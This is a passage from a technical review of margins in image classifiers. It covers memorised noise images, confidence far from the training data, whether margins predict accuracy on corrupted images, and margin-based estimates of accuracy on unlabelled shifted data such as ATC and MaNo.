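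This reproduces both parts of the puzzle, small margins and equal ones, for samples that are far apart. Noise images roughly meet the condition on angles, since the cosine of the angle between two typical ones is about 0.15. But the theorem does not allow clusters of similar samples, which digits form, so it does not cover a training set that mixes digits with noise. It also applies only to two-layer networks and to data points that all have the same length. At most, it shows that small margins need not come from close neighbours with other labels.

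### Whether noise images use up capacity

Theunissen and colleagues argue that noise images slightly reduce the margins of clean digits in small networks because fitting the noise takes up capacity that could otherwise enlarge those margins. The reduction disappears in large MNIST networks, as expected if limited capacity causes it. Limited capacity might also explain why the noise images themselves have small margins, particularly if the network fits them late, when little capacity is left.

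The evidence for late fitting comes from Theunissen, Davel and Barnard (2020), in *Benign interpolation of noise in deep learning*. They trained networks with ten hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST, FashionMNIST and a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and corrupted varying shares of the training samples. When they stopped training at the best validation performance, the networks had fitted nearly all of the clean samples but a smaller share of the corrupted ones.

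However, a late start should matter little after long training. Suppose a sample's output margin $m$ grows at a rate of $e^{-m}$ per pass through the data, so that it reaches $\ln(1+t)$ $t$ passes after the network begins to fit the sample. If the network begins to fit clean samples after 5 of 100 passes and noise images after 50, their output margins end at 4.56 and 3.93. The margin for noise images is only 14 per cent smaller, and the difference shrinks with further training. Real training is less regular, but a late start alone seems to have a small effect.

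Lack of capacity does not convincingly explain the noise images' low margins either. Their margins remained below those of clean digits even in networks with 10,000 hidden units, and MNIST margins seemed to level off as the networks grew. If capacity were the main limit, the difference should have shrunk as it did for the clean digits. In the 2020 experiments, noise images also had almost no effect on test error until too few real images remained to learn from. This suggests that fitting the noise took little away from learning the real task, although those networks were far larger than they needed to be.

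Theunissen, Davel and Barnard also examined which hidden units respond to which samples. Only the samples that activate a ReLU unit, giving it an output above zero, can change its incoming weights. For each unit and class, they calculated the share $q$ of corrupted samples among those that activate the unit, and then a score called polarisation:

$$\text{polarisation} = 2\left|\tfrac{1}{2} - q\right|$$

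The score is 0 for an equal mixture and 1 if all the samples are of one type. Units were strongly polarised, especially when the corrupted samples were noise images. The score is harder to interpret at low noise levels, because a unit that responds to all images equally often would score 0.6 if 20 per cent of the training images were noise. The score is most informative when half of the images are noise, because such a unit would then score 0.

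The separation supports the argument about neighbours more than the argument about capacity. If digits and noise images activate mostly different units, $K$ between them is small, and the updates from thousands of digits hardly change the output near a noise image.

### Training on the surroundings of noise images

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, came close to testing the role of incentives directly by adding one. To make networks unsure about noise, they filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised high confidence on them, with equal probability for every class as the target.

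They compared two versions, one that applied the penalty at the noise image itself and one that first searched for the image with the highest confidence within a change of 0.3 per pixel and applied the penalty there. They then ran a stronger search of the same kind around new noise images. The table shows the average confidence at the images this search found.

| Training data | Ordinary training (%) | Penalty at noise images (%) | Penalty at worst nearby images (%) |
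|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 10.2 | 16.2 |
| SVHN | 100.0 | 94.6 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 1.3 |

With the simpler penalty, the networks learned to give low-confidence predictions on unaltered noise images from all four datasets. Except on MNIST, however, a limited change to these images was enough to raise the confidence in some class to almost 100%. When the penalty covered the area around each noise image, confidence became low there too, and test error differed from that of ordinary training by less than half a percentage point.

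This is the best available evidence for the incentive hypothesis, but it is indirect. On MNIST, where noise images are clearly far from the training data, the simpler penalty was enough. However, Hein and colleagues measured confidence, not distance to the boundary. Their networks could also treat all noise alike, whereas those of Theunissen and colleagues had to memorise a label for each of thousands of noise images, and enlarging the margins around those images may be much harder.

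### Distant inputs that the network has never seen

Distant inputs that the network receives only after training can behave quite differently from noise images in the training set, because the network has to fit labels only for the images it is trained on.

In a ReLU network without biases (the constants that each layer normally adds), multiplying an input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every logit by $\alpha$. If two logits are equal at a point $z$, they are also equal at $\alpha z$. The whole boundary therefore keeps its shape when it is stretched from the origin, and

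$$m_{\text{in}}(\alpha x) = \alpha\, m_{\text{in}}(x)$$

For example, if an input has a logit lead of 2 and a margin of 0.4, scaling it up fivefold gives a lead of 10 and a margin of 2. With two classes, the network's confidence rises from 88 to 99.995 per cent. Moving away from the data in this way increases the margin without limit, even though the network had no training data in the new region.

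Hein and colleagues prove a related result for ReLU networks with biases. Such a network divides input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. If we multiply an input by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the differences between logits grow linearly with $\alpha$, except in rare cases where two classes have equal slopes. For almost every starting input, the confidence in one class therefore approaches 100 per cent.

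The researchers checked this by scaling up random noise. The median factor needed to reach 99.9 per cent confidence was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled inputs were not valid images, because their pixel values exceeded the permitted maximum. When the researchers moved those values back into range, confidence still exceeded 95 per cent in at least 98.7 per cent of cases. But the theorem itself does not apply to valid images, because their pixel values are bounded.

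By contrast, Hein and colleagues also prove that a kernel classifier made only of Gaussian bumps gives every class almost the same probability far from all the training samples. For example, suppose there are ten classes and the bump weights of any two classes differ by at most 100 in total. Each class has a probability between 9 and 11 per cent at any point more than $3.7s$ from every training sample.

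Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the predictions of ordinary networks often move towards one constant output as inputs become less like the training data. They trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on shifted data, such as blurred photographs, sketches and reviews by different users. They measured how unusual the new data were by how easily a separate small classifier could tell them from the training data. The constant output was close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training set.

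The researchers attribute this to a weaker signal inside the network. In MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, activations for rotated digits and noisy photographs aligned less closely with the later layers' weights than activations for normal images did. Less of the signal therefore passed through each layer, and the biases increasingly determined the output. When the researchers set a late layer's activations to zero, the output was close to the constant prediction.

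The two findings are compatible because inputs can differ from the training data in different ways. In a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1, the lead is the length of the input times the cosine of its angle to the weights. A digit of length 9 with a cosine of 0.5 has a lead of 4.5. A noise image of the same length with a cosine of 0.05 has a lead of 0.45, but scaling it up tenfold raises the lead to 4.5. Hein's theorem applies as the length grows without limit, while the theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues covers only inputs of length at most 1. Hein and colleagues' own experiments show both effects. Their MNIST network had an average confidence of 99.1 per cent on test digits and 46.3 per cent on unscaled noise images.

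Predictions usually revert to a constant, but not always. Digits altered to fool an MNIST network produced larger activations than unaltered digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. In networks that estimated age from photographs, blur moved predictions toward the constant, but impulse noise, which adds speckles, increased the estimated age. Kang and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

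Neither set of confidence results determines the distance to the boundary. A weaker signal from an input shrinks the top class's lead over the runner-up, but it may also shrink the slope of that lead, and the input margin depends on the ratio of the two. In the kernel illustration, an isolated training sample's margin would even grow if its surroundings were close to a tie. Changing the background value from $-1$ to $-0.1$ moves the boundary from $1.18s$ to $2.19s$.

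Kang's results also provide little evidence about the networks that memorised noise images. A new image made with the same kind of noise would be in-distribution for them, because a fifth of the MNIST training set looked like it, although its label would be unpredictable.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

A first test could use existing networks and record the output margin and the length of its gradient at each noise image and clean digit. If noise images have smaller output margins than clean digits, late fitting or weak updates may be responsible. If the output margins are similar but the gradients are longer at noise images, the output changes more steeply there, as it would around an isolated bump, and fading updates alone would not explain the difference.

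Separating isolation from competition for shared weights requires new training runs. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Change to the training set or network | If isolation limits the margins | If noise images compete for shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the number of noise images | No change | Margins grow, by a factor of up to about 1.4 in the linear example |
| Move the noise images farther from all other samples at constant length | No change beyond a certain distance | Margins grow only if the images overlap less in the weights they use |
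| Widen the network | Little change once it fits every sample | Margins approach those of clean digits |
| Add varied copies of each noise image with the same label | Margins grow | No growth, or smaller margins |

The last change is probably the most informative, because it gives a noise image neighbours without bringing it closer to samples with other labels. The copies would need to differ from the original in many directions, since the nearest boundary point may lie in a direction that a few copies do not cover. Adding new random variations at every pass through the data would help. Exact duplicates could serve as a control, because they increase the image's weight in training without filling the space around it.

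One could test the incentive hypothesis directly by penalising small input margins, as Elsayed and colleagues did, but only for the noise images. If the noise images' margins grew and the network still fitted every label with the same test error, a missing incentive would be a good explanation. If the network could enlarge those margins only by misclassifying other samples or shrinking the clean digits' margins, capacity would matter more than the existing results suggest.

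## Whether margins predict accuracy on corrupted test images

Unlike training on noise images, adding noise to test images does not change the network or its margins. Those margins might still predict which network will lose less accuracy, and a short calculation shows why for random noise.

### Gaussian noise and a flat boundary

Suppose a test image lies at a distance $d$ from a flat decision boundary, and we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, because the rest moves the image parallel to it. Such noise has the same spread in every direction, so this part also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, however many pixels the image has. The label flips if this part exceeds $d$, which happens with probability

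$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For $d = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, this is $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3 per cent.

If a network classifies every clean test image correctly with a margin of 1, this noise therefore causes it to misclassify 2.3 per cent of them. If half of the images instead have a margin of 0.2 and the other half 1.8, the average margin is still 1, but the noise flips about 34 per cent of the first half and 0.02 per cent of the second. The network then misclassifies about 17 per cent of all the images, because moving half of them closer to the boundary adds far more errors than moving the other half away removes.

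The strength of the noise can change which of two networks is more accurate. In the next table, every image has a margin of 0.6 in the even network, while the uneven network has the same mixture of 0.2 and 1.8 margins as before.

| Noise $s$ | Errors of even network (%) | Errors of uneven network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 17.2 |
| 1 | 27.4 | 22.8 |
| 2 | 38.2 | 32.2 |

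The uneven network has the larger average margin, 1.0 against 0.6, but it makes fewer errors only at the two stronger noise levels, so no single summary of the margins can rank the two networks correctly at every level. When $s$ is large compared with the margins, the flip rate is roughly $0.5 - 0.4\,d/s$, which is linear in $d$, so the average margin determines the error rate. When $s$ is small, nearly all the errors come from the smallest margins, so a low percentile is a better guide than the mean.

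The calculation also uses the margins of test images, whereas generalisation measures use the margins of training images. Training margins can be larger than test margins, as in the examples of Nagarajan and Kolter.

### Why random noise does so little damage

In 3,072 dimensions, noise with $s = 0.5$ has a length of about $0.5 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 28$. An image with a margin of 1 keeps its label 98 per cent of the time under this noise, although a change barely longer than 1 would flip the label if it pointed towards the nearest point on the decision boundary.

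Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove a bound for noise of limited length. If we pick a point at random from a ball of radius $r$ around a sample in $n$ dimensions, and the sample lies at a distance $d \le r$ from a flat boundary, then

$$P(\text{flip}) \le \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball ten times as wide as the margin, the chance is at most about one in ten million. A random direction is almost parallel to the boundary, so noise ten times as long as the margin typically covers less than a fifth of the distance to the boundary. The number of dimensions matters in this bound but not in the earlier formula, because the bound holds the total length of the noise fixed. The earlier formula fixes the amount of noise per pixel, so an image with more pixels receives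 longer noise, which cancels the effect of a smaller fraction of it pointing towards the boundary.

Sutton and colleagues also compared the two kinds of change in trained networks. They searched for a small adversarial change to each image. Where they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes up to a given multiple of its length, and counted the image as susceptible to noise if any of these changed the network's label. For the three smaller datasets, each network separated two classes, and the table gives the median over several pairs of classes. For ImageNet, they used existing networks with 1,000 classes.

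| Test images | Dimensions | Fooled by attack (%) | Of these, fooled by noise up to 5 times as long (%) | Up to 10 times as long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 784 | 53.0 | 13.4 | 57.4 |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0 | 5.1 | 36.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0 | 2.6 | 40.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2 | not reported | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1 | not reported | 1.4 |

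Random noise was much less harmful than the attack in every case, and least harmful in the space with the most dimensions. But the results don't closely match those expected from a flat boundary. If each attempt had a one in ten million chance of success, 2,000 attempts should fool the model on about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but they fooled it on 41 per cent. Curved boundaries could explain the difference, and so could attacks that missed the nearest point on the boundary. If each attack was 1.6 times as long as the true margin, a flat boundary would also give about 41 per cent.

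Curvature can also make noise less harmful. Suppose the region with the wrong label is a thin slab between distances 1 and 1.1. With $s = 0.5$, the noise lands inside it 0.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent if the region extended indefinitely. If the region is a small pocket, noise almost never hits it, although an attacker can still find it. Two networks with equal margins may therefore differ considerably in their accuracy on noisy images.

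### Why blur and fog are different

Blur doesn't spread its effect evenly over all directions. It averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail and leaves broad areas of light and dark mostly intact. Fog lightens broad areas and reduces contrast. For a given image, each of them produces a displacement $v$, the corrupted image minus the clean one, and with a flat boundary the label flips if

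$$\lVert v \rVert_2 \cos\theta > d$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the displacement and the shortest path to the boundary. Suppose the displacement has length 8 and the margin is 0.5. If the cosine is 0.05, the image moves 0.4 towards the boundary and keeps its label. If the cosine is 0.1, it moves 0.8 and crosses. A negative cosine takes the image farther from the boundary, so the corruption makes the classifier more confident in the right answer.

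The two mango classifiers from the discussion of constrained margins show that the classifier with the larger margin can be the one that fails on a corrupted input. For a ripe mango with colour 0.7 and softness 0.8, the classifier that uses only colour had an input margin of 0.3, and the one that uses both values had a margin of 0.4. Suppose a faulty sensor reads the softness as 0.2. The lead of "ripe" in the second classifier falls from 2 to −0.4, so its answer changes. The first classifier does not use softness, so its answer stays the same despite its smaller margin.

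Margins in particular directions might therefore predict the effect of blur or fog better than the shortest distance does. Constrained margins could plausibly do this for fog, since the top principal components of photographs also tend to describe broad areas of light and dark. The PGDL results don't test this, because they concern accuracy on uncorrupted test images.

### When output margins track input margins

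The large experiments on corrupted images use output margins, which take much less computation than input margins. An input margin is roughly the output margin divided by its slope with respect to the input, so the two measures can rank the fragility of images differently. For example, an image with an output margin of 2 and a slope of 5 lies about 0.4 from the boundary, while one with an output margin of 3 and a slope of 10 lies only about 0.3 away.

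A network is margin-consistent if its output margins and input margins rank samples in the same order. A linear classifier with two classes is always margin-consistent, because the slope of its output margin is the same everywhere. A deep network is margin-consistent if this slope varies little between images, or if images with larger output margins tend to have smaller slopes. In such a network, a small output margin signals that an image lies close to the boundary, and it takes little computation to measure.

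Margin consistency within each network isn't enough to compare networks by their output margins, because inflated logits raise a network's margins without changing how those margins rank its images.

### A benchmark with corrupted CIFAR-10 images

Nakai and colleagues tested how well 40 generalisation measures predict performance on two altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. CIFAR-10-C contains images degraded by common corruptions such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-P contains short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. Both versions keep the original labels.

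They trained a three-layer convolutional network, the residual network ResNetV2-32, and Network in Network, which puts small networks inside its convolutional layers. Each run made 100 passes through the data, and the runs covered many combinations of optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. For Network in Network, they also varied depth and width. A total of 12,975 runs finished. They computed the measures only from the original CIFAR-10 training data, without any corrupted images.

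The benchmark's margin measure is the inverse of the tenth-percentile output margin, as in *Fantastic Generalization Measures*. In the invented example above, the tenth percentile would rank the even network higher, correctly for weak noise but not for strong noise. Other measures in the benchmark divide the size of the weights by this margin. The benchmark doesn't include average margins or input margins.

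Nakai and colleagues tried to predict two gaps in accuracy. The first is training accuracy minus accuracy on corrupted images. The second is accuracy on clean test images minus accuracy on corrupted ones, which isolates the effect of the corruption. The table gives the granulated Kendall score of the inverse margin. A positive score means that networks with smaller margins tend to have larger gaps.

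| Target | Three-layer network | ResNetV2-32 | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training minus clean test | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Training minus CIFAR-10-C | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Training minus CIFAR-10-P | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Clean test minus CIFAR-10-C | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.28 |
| Clean test minus CIFAR-10-P | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.29 |

For Network in Network, the inverse margin had the highest score of all 40 measures on both training-to-corrupted gaps. If there are no ties, a score of 0.44 means that about 72 per cent of pairs are in the right order. For the other two designs on CIFAR-10-C, the share is about 53 per cent, little better than guessing. For ResNetV2-32, the margin gave no useful information about how much accuracy would fall under corruption.

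Margins predicted the generalisation gap better on corrupted images than on clean ones in all three designs, when the gap was measured from training accuracy. Weight decay accounts for part of this difference. When networks differed only in weight decay, the inverse margin scored an average of −0.22 for the clean gap and 0.22 for the CIFAR-10-C gap across the designs. Smaller margins went with a smaller gap on clean images but a larger one on corrupted images. For learning rate, the scores were similar, at 0.36 for the clean gap and 0.31 for the CIFAR-10-C gap.

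Dividing the Euclidean length of the weights by the margin removed most of the margin's predictive value, and the resulting ratio scored between −0.08 and 0.02 on CIFAR-10-C in the three designs. The average across all ten norm and margin measures was between −0.04 and 0.03 on the same target, which hides the good result for the margin alone.

The main CIFAR-10-P correlations come from Gaussian noise at a single severity. Nakai and colleagues also tested whether results on one benchmark help to choose measures for the other, and they describe that test as crossing two versions of Gaussian noise. According to the flat-boundary argument, margins are most likely to predict accuracy under this kind of noise, so the benchmark is weaker evidence about blur and fog.

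### Using a measure to choose a network

Nakai and colleagues then asked how good a network one would get by trusting a single measure. They grouped the runs into 26 candidate sets, each with one network design, one series of runs and one of the two benchmarks. From each set, a measure picked one network, usually the one with the lowest value. The researchers scored the choice by its normalised regret:

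$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{gap of the chosen network} - \text{smallest gap in the set}}{\text{largest gap in the set} - \text{smallest gap in the set}}$$

The gap is the training accuracy minus the accuracy on corrupted images. If the gaps in a set range from 20 to 40 points and the chosen network has a gap of 24, the regret is 0.2. The main analysis kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. Removing this threshold added two candidate sets, and the last column shows the results without it.

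| Basis of the choice | Regret, main analysis | Regret, no threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness scaled by distance from initial weights | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.243 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.292 |
| Inverse margin | 0.195 | 0.303 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |
| Weights' Euclidean length divided by margin | 0.550 | 0.354 |

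In the main analysis, choosing by inverse margin halves the regret of a random choice, but does no better than choosing by training loss, which is simpler, or by accuracy on a clean validation set. The input gradient and sharpness appear to do better than the margin, but this is uncertain. The 95 per cent intervals for the input gradient (0.088 to 0.189) and the margin (0.131 to 0.264) overlap, and they do not account for the network designs and training runs that candidate sets share.

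The input-gradient norm is related to the margin. It measures how fast the loss changes as the input changes. With two classes, its value for a sample with output margin $m$ is

$$\lVert \nabla_x \text{loss} \rVert_2 = \frac{\lVert \nabla_x m \rVert_2}{1 + e^{m}}$$

so it is small when the lead is large or the slope is shallow. A lead of 2 with a slope of 5 gives 0.60. Doubling all the logits gives a lead of 4 and a slope of 10, and the value falls to 0.18, although the boundary has not moved. The measure's success is therefore not clear evidence that a larger distance to the boundary protects against corruption. It may partly reflect how confidently the network fits its training data, which the training loss also measures.

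The ratio of weights to margin did worse than a random choice in the main analysis, which applied a threshold on training loss, but better than a random choice when the threshold was removed. Nakai and colleagues did not set the threshold in advance. It excluded about a quarter of the runs and narrowed the range of training loss, which is also one of the measures under test. For this reason, they call the rankings exploratory.

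Another limitation is that a network can have a small gap and still have low accuracy. A network with 70 per cent accuracy on its training data and 45 per cent on corrupted images has a gap of 25 points. One that scores 100 and 60 per cent has a gap of 40 points, but most people would prefer it. This matters little in the main analysis. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that image is at least 0.69. A network with an average loss of 0.01 can therefore misclassify at most 1.4 per cent of its training images, and choosing the smallest gap is almost the same as choosing the highest accuracy on corrupted images. Without the loss threshold, a measure may have low regret because it picks networks that fit their training data badly.

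Corruption severity made no clear difference to the margin's usefulness. At individual severity levels of CIFAR-10-C, the margin's regret ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 without a steady trend, but each level had only four to ten candidate sets. The results also come from small convolutional networks and don't extend to transformers or to training with heavy data augmentation.

### Training for larger margins

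If larger margins protect against corruption, a network trained to have them should lose less accuracy on corrupted images. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, proposes a training loss called MaCS, which adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + 0.1\, \max\big(0,\, 1 - m_{\text{out}}(x)\big)^2 + 0.5\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x) \,\Vert\, p(\tilde{x})\big)$$

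The middle term penalises output margins below 1. An image with a margin of 0.4 adds $0.1 \times 0.6^2 = 0.036$ to the loss, and one with a margin of 2 adds nothing, so the penalty concentrates on the images whose predicted class noise would change first. The last term compares the network's class probabilities $p$ for the image with those for $\tilde{x}$, a copy with mild noise or blur, and is zero if the two sets are identical.

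Khazem's training method, MaCS, aims for both a large output margin and logits that change slowly under noise, because a large margin guarantees a large distance to the decision boundary only if it shrinks slowly as the input changes. On CIFAR-100, the ratio of the output margin to the average change in the logits per unit of random noise rose from 0.47 with ordinary training to 1.03 with MaCS. These ratios are not guaranteed distances, because the logits can change faster than average in some directions.

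The larger output margins do not seem to come mainly from inflated logits. The mean margin on CIFAR-100 test images rose by 58 per cent, from 2.31 to 3.64, while the length of the logit vector rose by about 6 per cent. However, Khazem reports the same two mean margins for ResNet-50 and for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional design, so one of the tables may have the wrong label.

Khazem tested the networks on 19 types of corruption at five severities. The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-50, with the fall in accuracy calculated in the last column. Label smoothing trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence, and Mixup trains it on blends of images.

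| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 39.9 | 47.7 |
| Label smoothing | 88.9 | 41.9 | 47.0 |
| Mixup | 89.6 | 42.7 | 47.0 |
| MaCS | 91.1 | 43.5 | 47.6 |

MaCS has the highest accuracy on corrupted images, but it beats ordinary training by about 3.5 points on both clean and corrupted images, so corruption lowers accuracy by about the same amount with either method. On CIFAR-100, the same network design gained 5.8 points on clean images and 4.6 on corrupted ones, so corruption lowered its accuracy slightly more than it did with ordinary training. The results for ConvNeXt-Tiny support the method better. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 2.1 points on clean images and by 6.5 points on corrupted ones, from 24.8 to 31.3 per cent.

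Some of the benefit may come from the noise and blur in the training loss, which resemble corruptions in the test. To check this, Khazem measured the gains separately for each family of corruptions, using ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points for noise and 2.3 for blur, but only by 0.8 for weather effects such as fog and 1.3 for digital faults. The method therefore seems to help a little with corruptions it did not train on. However, these figures are hard to reconcile with the table above, which gives an average gain of 3.6 points for the same network and dataset, more than the gain for any single family.

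None of the corruption results separates the margin penalty from the consistency penalty. Khazem tested each penalty alone only on clean CIFAR-100 images, using ConvNeXt-Tiny. Accuracy rose from 75.5 per cent to 75.9 per cent with the margin penalty and to 76.2 per cent with the consistency penalty. The consistency penalty could also improve accuracy on noisy images without moving the nearest boundary much. When Sutton and colleagues added strong random noise to CIFAR-10 training images, the networks remained almost as easy to fool with small adversarial changes, and their accuracy fell considerably.

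## Estimating accuracy from margins on unlabelled data of another distribution

Training margins may help to rank networks by their accuracy on corrupted images, as they did for one of the three designs that Nakai and colleagues tested, but they cannot show how accurate a network will be on a particular set of new images. To estimate that, researchers measure margins on the new images themselves. They usually have no labels for these images, so they use the difference between the two highest logits, $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(2)}$:

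$$m_{\text{u}}(x) = f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(2)}(x)$$

This unlabelled margin equals the output margin when the network's prediction is correct. When the prediction is wrong, the output margin is negative but the unlabelled margin is still positive, so the unlabelled margin cannot distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer.

### Margins and confidence

Most methods use the network's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any class. With two classes, the usual conversion of logits to probabilities (softmax) makes confidence a function of the unlabelled margin alone:

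$$p_{\max}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_{\text{u}}(x)}}$$

A margin of 2 always gives a confidence of 88 per cent, and an image with a larger margin always has a higher confidence. With $K$ classes, the other logits matter too:

$$p_{\max}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=2}^{K} e^{-(f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(j)}(x))}}$$

With ten classes and a margin of 2, the confidence is close to 88 per cent if eight classes score far below the top two, but only 45 per cent if the nine other classes tie for second place. Margin and confidence can therefore rank two images differently. An image with a margin of 3 and nine classes tied for second place has a confidence of 69 per cent, which is lower than that of an image with a margin of 2 and only one class close to the top.

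### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC). It needs a trained network, some labelled validation data from the source (the distribution of the training data) and unlabelled data from the new distribution. Each sample gets a score $s(x)$, such as its confidence. One chooses the threshold $t$ so that the share of source samples below it equals the network's error rate on them:

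$$\Pr_{\text{source}}[s(x) < t] = \text{source error}$$

The estimated error on the new data is the share of new samples below the same threshold. With two classes, the unlabelled margin gives the same estimate as confidence, because both rank the samples in the same order. The following invented example therefore uses margins. The network misclassifies the two source images marked with an asterisk.

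| Images | Unlabelled margins | Share below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Source, labelled | 0.2\*, 0.5, 0.9\*, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2, 2.7, 3.1, 3.6, 4.4 | 20% |
| New, unlabelled | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0, 1.3, 1.7, 2.4, 2.9, 3.3 | 40% |

The source error is 20 per cent, so the threshold must lie between the second and third margins, for example at 0.7. Four of the ten new images have margins below it, so the estimated accuracy on the new data is 60 per cent.

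One correctly classified source image is below the threshold and one misclassified image is above it, so the threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, but the two errors cancel out in the accuracy estimate. ATC estimates accuracy correctly on new data only if such errors also cancel out there.

A simpler method estimates accuracy as the average confidence, which is about 75 per cent for the new images in the example. Doubling all the logits raises the average confidence to 84 per cent without changing any prediction. With ATC, the threshold doubles along with the margins, so the estimate stays at 60 per cent.

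### How accurate the estimates are

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on images and text. Before measuring confidence, they divided each network's logits by a constant chosen on source data to make its confidence match its accuracy more closely. The table gives the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The disagreement method estimates error as the share of new samples on which two networks trained on the same data disagree.

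| Training data | New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected photographs | 6.9 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic corruptions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet | New photographs and sketches | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet | Synthetic corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| MNIST | Other collections of digits | 14.8 | 24.4 | 2.4 |
| Amazon reviews | Other reviewers | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
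| Living-17 | Same subclasses, shifted images | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living-17 | New subclasses | 26.1 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row. Its worst result in this selection is for new subclasses in Living-17, a dataset that groups ImageNet classes into broader ones. This test is like training a network to recognise dogs from pictures of terriers and then testing it on poodles. The average error there was 14.5 points, which is too large for most practical purposes.

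If the true accuracy were 80 per cent, an estimate from labelling 100 random new images would be off by about 3 points on average. ATC is therefore about as accurate as a small labelled sample in its good cases and much less accurate in its bad ones.

### When the threshold carries over

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works for a simple kind of shift, in which a misleading pattern becomes more or less common. In a version with invented numbers, each sample has a label of $+1$ or $-1$ and two input values, $u$ and $z$. The useful value $u$ always has the same sign as the label, and its size is spread evenly between 0.5 and 4.5. The shortcut $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label in 80 per cent of source samples. The classifier's lead for class $+1$ is $u + 1.5z$.

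The classifier is right, with a margin of at least 2, when the shortcut matches the label. When the shortcut conflicts with the label, the classifier is wrong if the size of $u$ is below 1.5, which happens a quarter of the time. The source error is therefore $0.2 \times 0.25 = 5$ per cent. A threshold of 0.5 puts exactly 5 per cent of samples below it. These are the conflicting samples in which the size of $u$ is between 1 and 2, and half of them are errors.

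If the shortcut matches the label in only 20 per cent of new samples, the true error rises to $0.8 \times 0.25 = 20$ per cent. The estimate also rises to 20 per cent, because the conflicting samples have become more common but are otherwise unchanged.

The estimate fails if the useful value also becomes weaker. If its size is spread between 0.5 and 1.5, the classifier gets every conflicting sample wrong, so the true error is 80 per cent. Only half of those samples have margins below 0.5, so ATC estimates an error of 40 per cent. Garg and colleagues describe the same kind of failure, where a narrower range for the useful value makes ATC overestimate accuracy.

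### MaNo

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, propose a score that needs no labels at all. It starts from the last layer of the network, which is linear. If $h$ is the list of activations that enters this layer and $w_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$, then the class's logit is $w_k \cdot h$, and the distance from $h$ to the plane on which that logit is zero is

$$\frac{|w_k \cdot h|}{\lVert w_k \rVert_2}$$

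Xie and colleagues call this plane the decision boundary of class $k$. However, the predicted label depends on differences between logits, so it need not change at this plane. For instance, adding 10 to every logit changes their distances from zero but leaves every prediction the same.

Their argument for the score assumes low-density separation, meaning that good boundaries run through regions with few samples. If many new samples lie close to the boundaries, the network is probably less accurate on them.

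To compute the score, one converts each sample's logits into positive shares $\sigma_{ik}$ that add up to 1, then combines the shares of all $N$ samples and $K$ classes:

$$S = \left( \frac{1}{NK} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_{ik}^{\,4} \right)^{1/4}$$

The fourth power gives the most weight to large shares. With ten classes, the score is 0.10 if the network spreads its shares evenly for every sample and 0.56 if it puts each sample's entire share on a single class. The score is not itself an estimate of accuracy, but researchers can fit a line that converts it into one if they have some labelled data from similar shifts.

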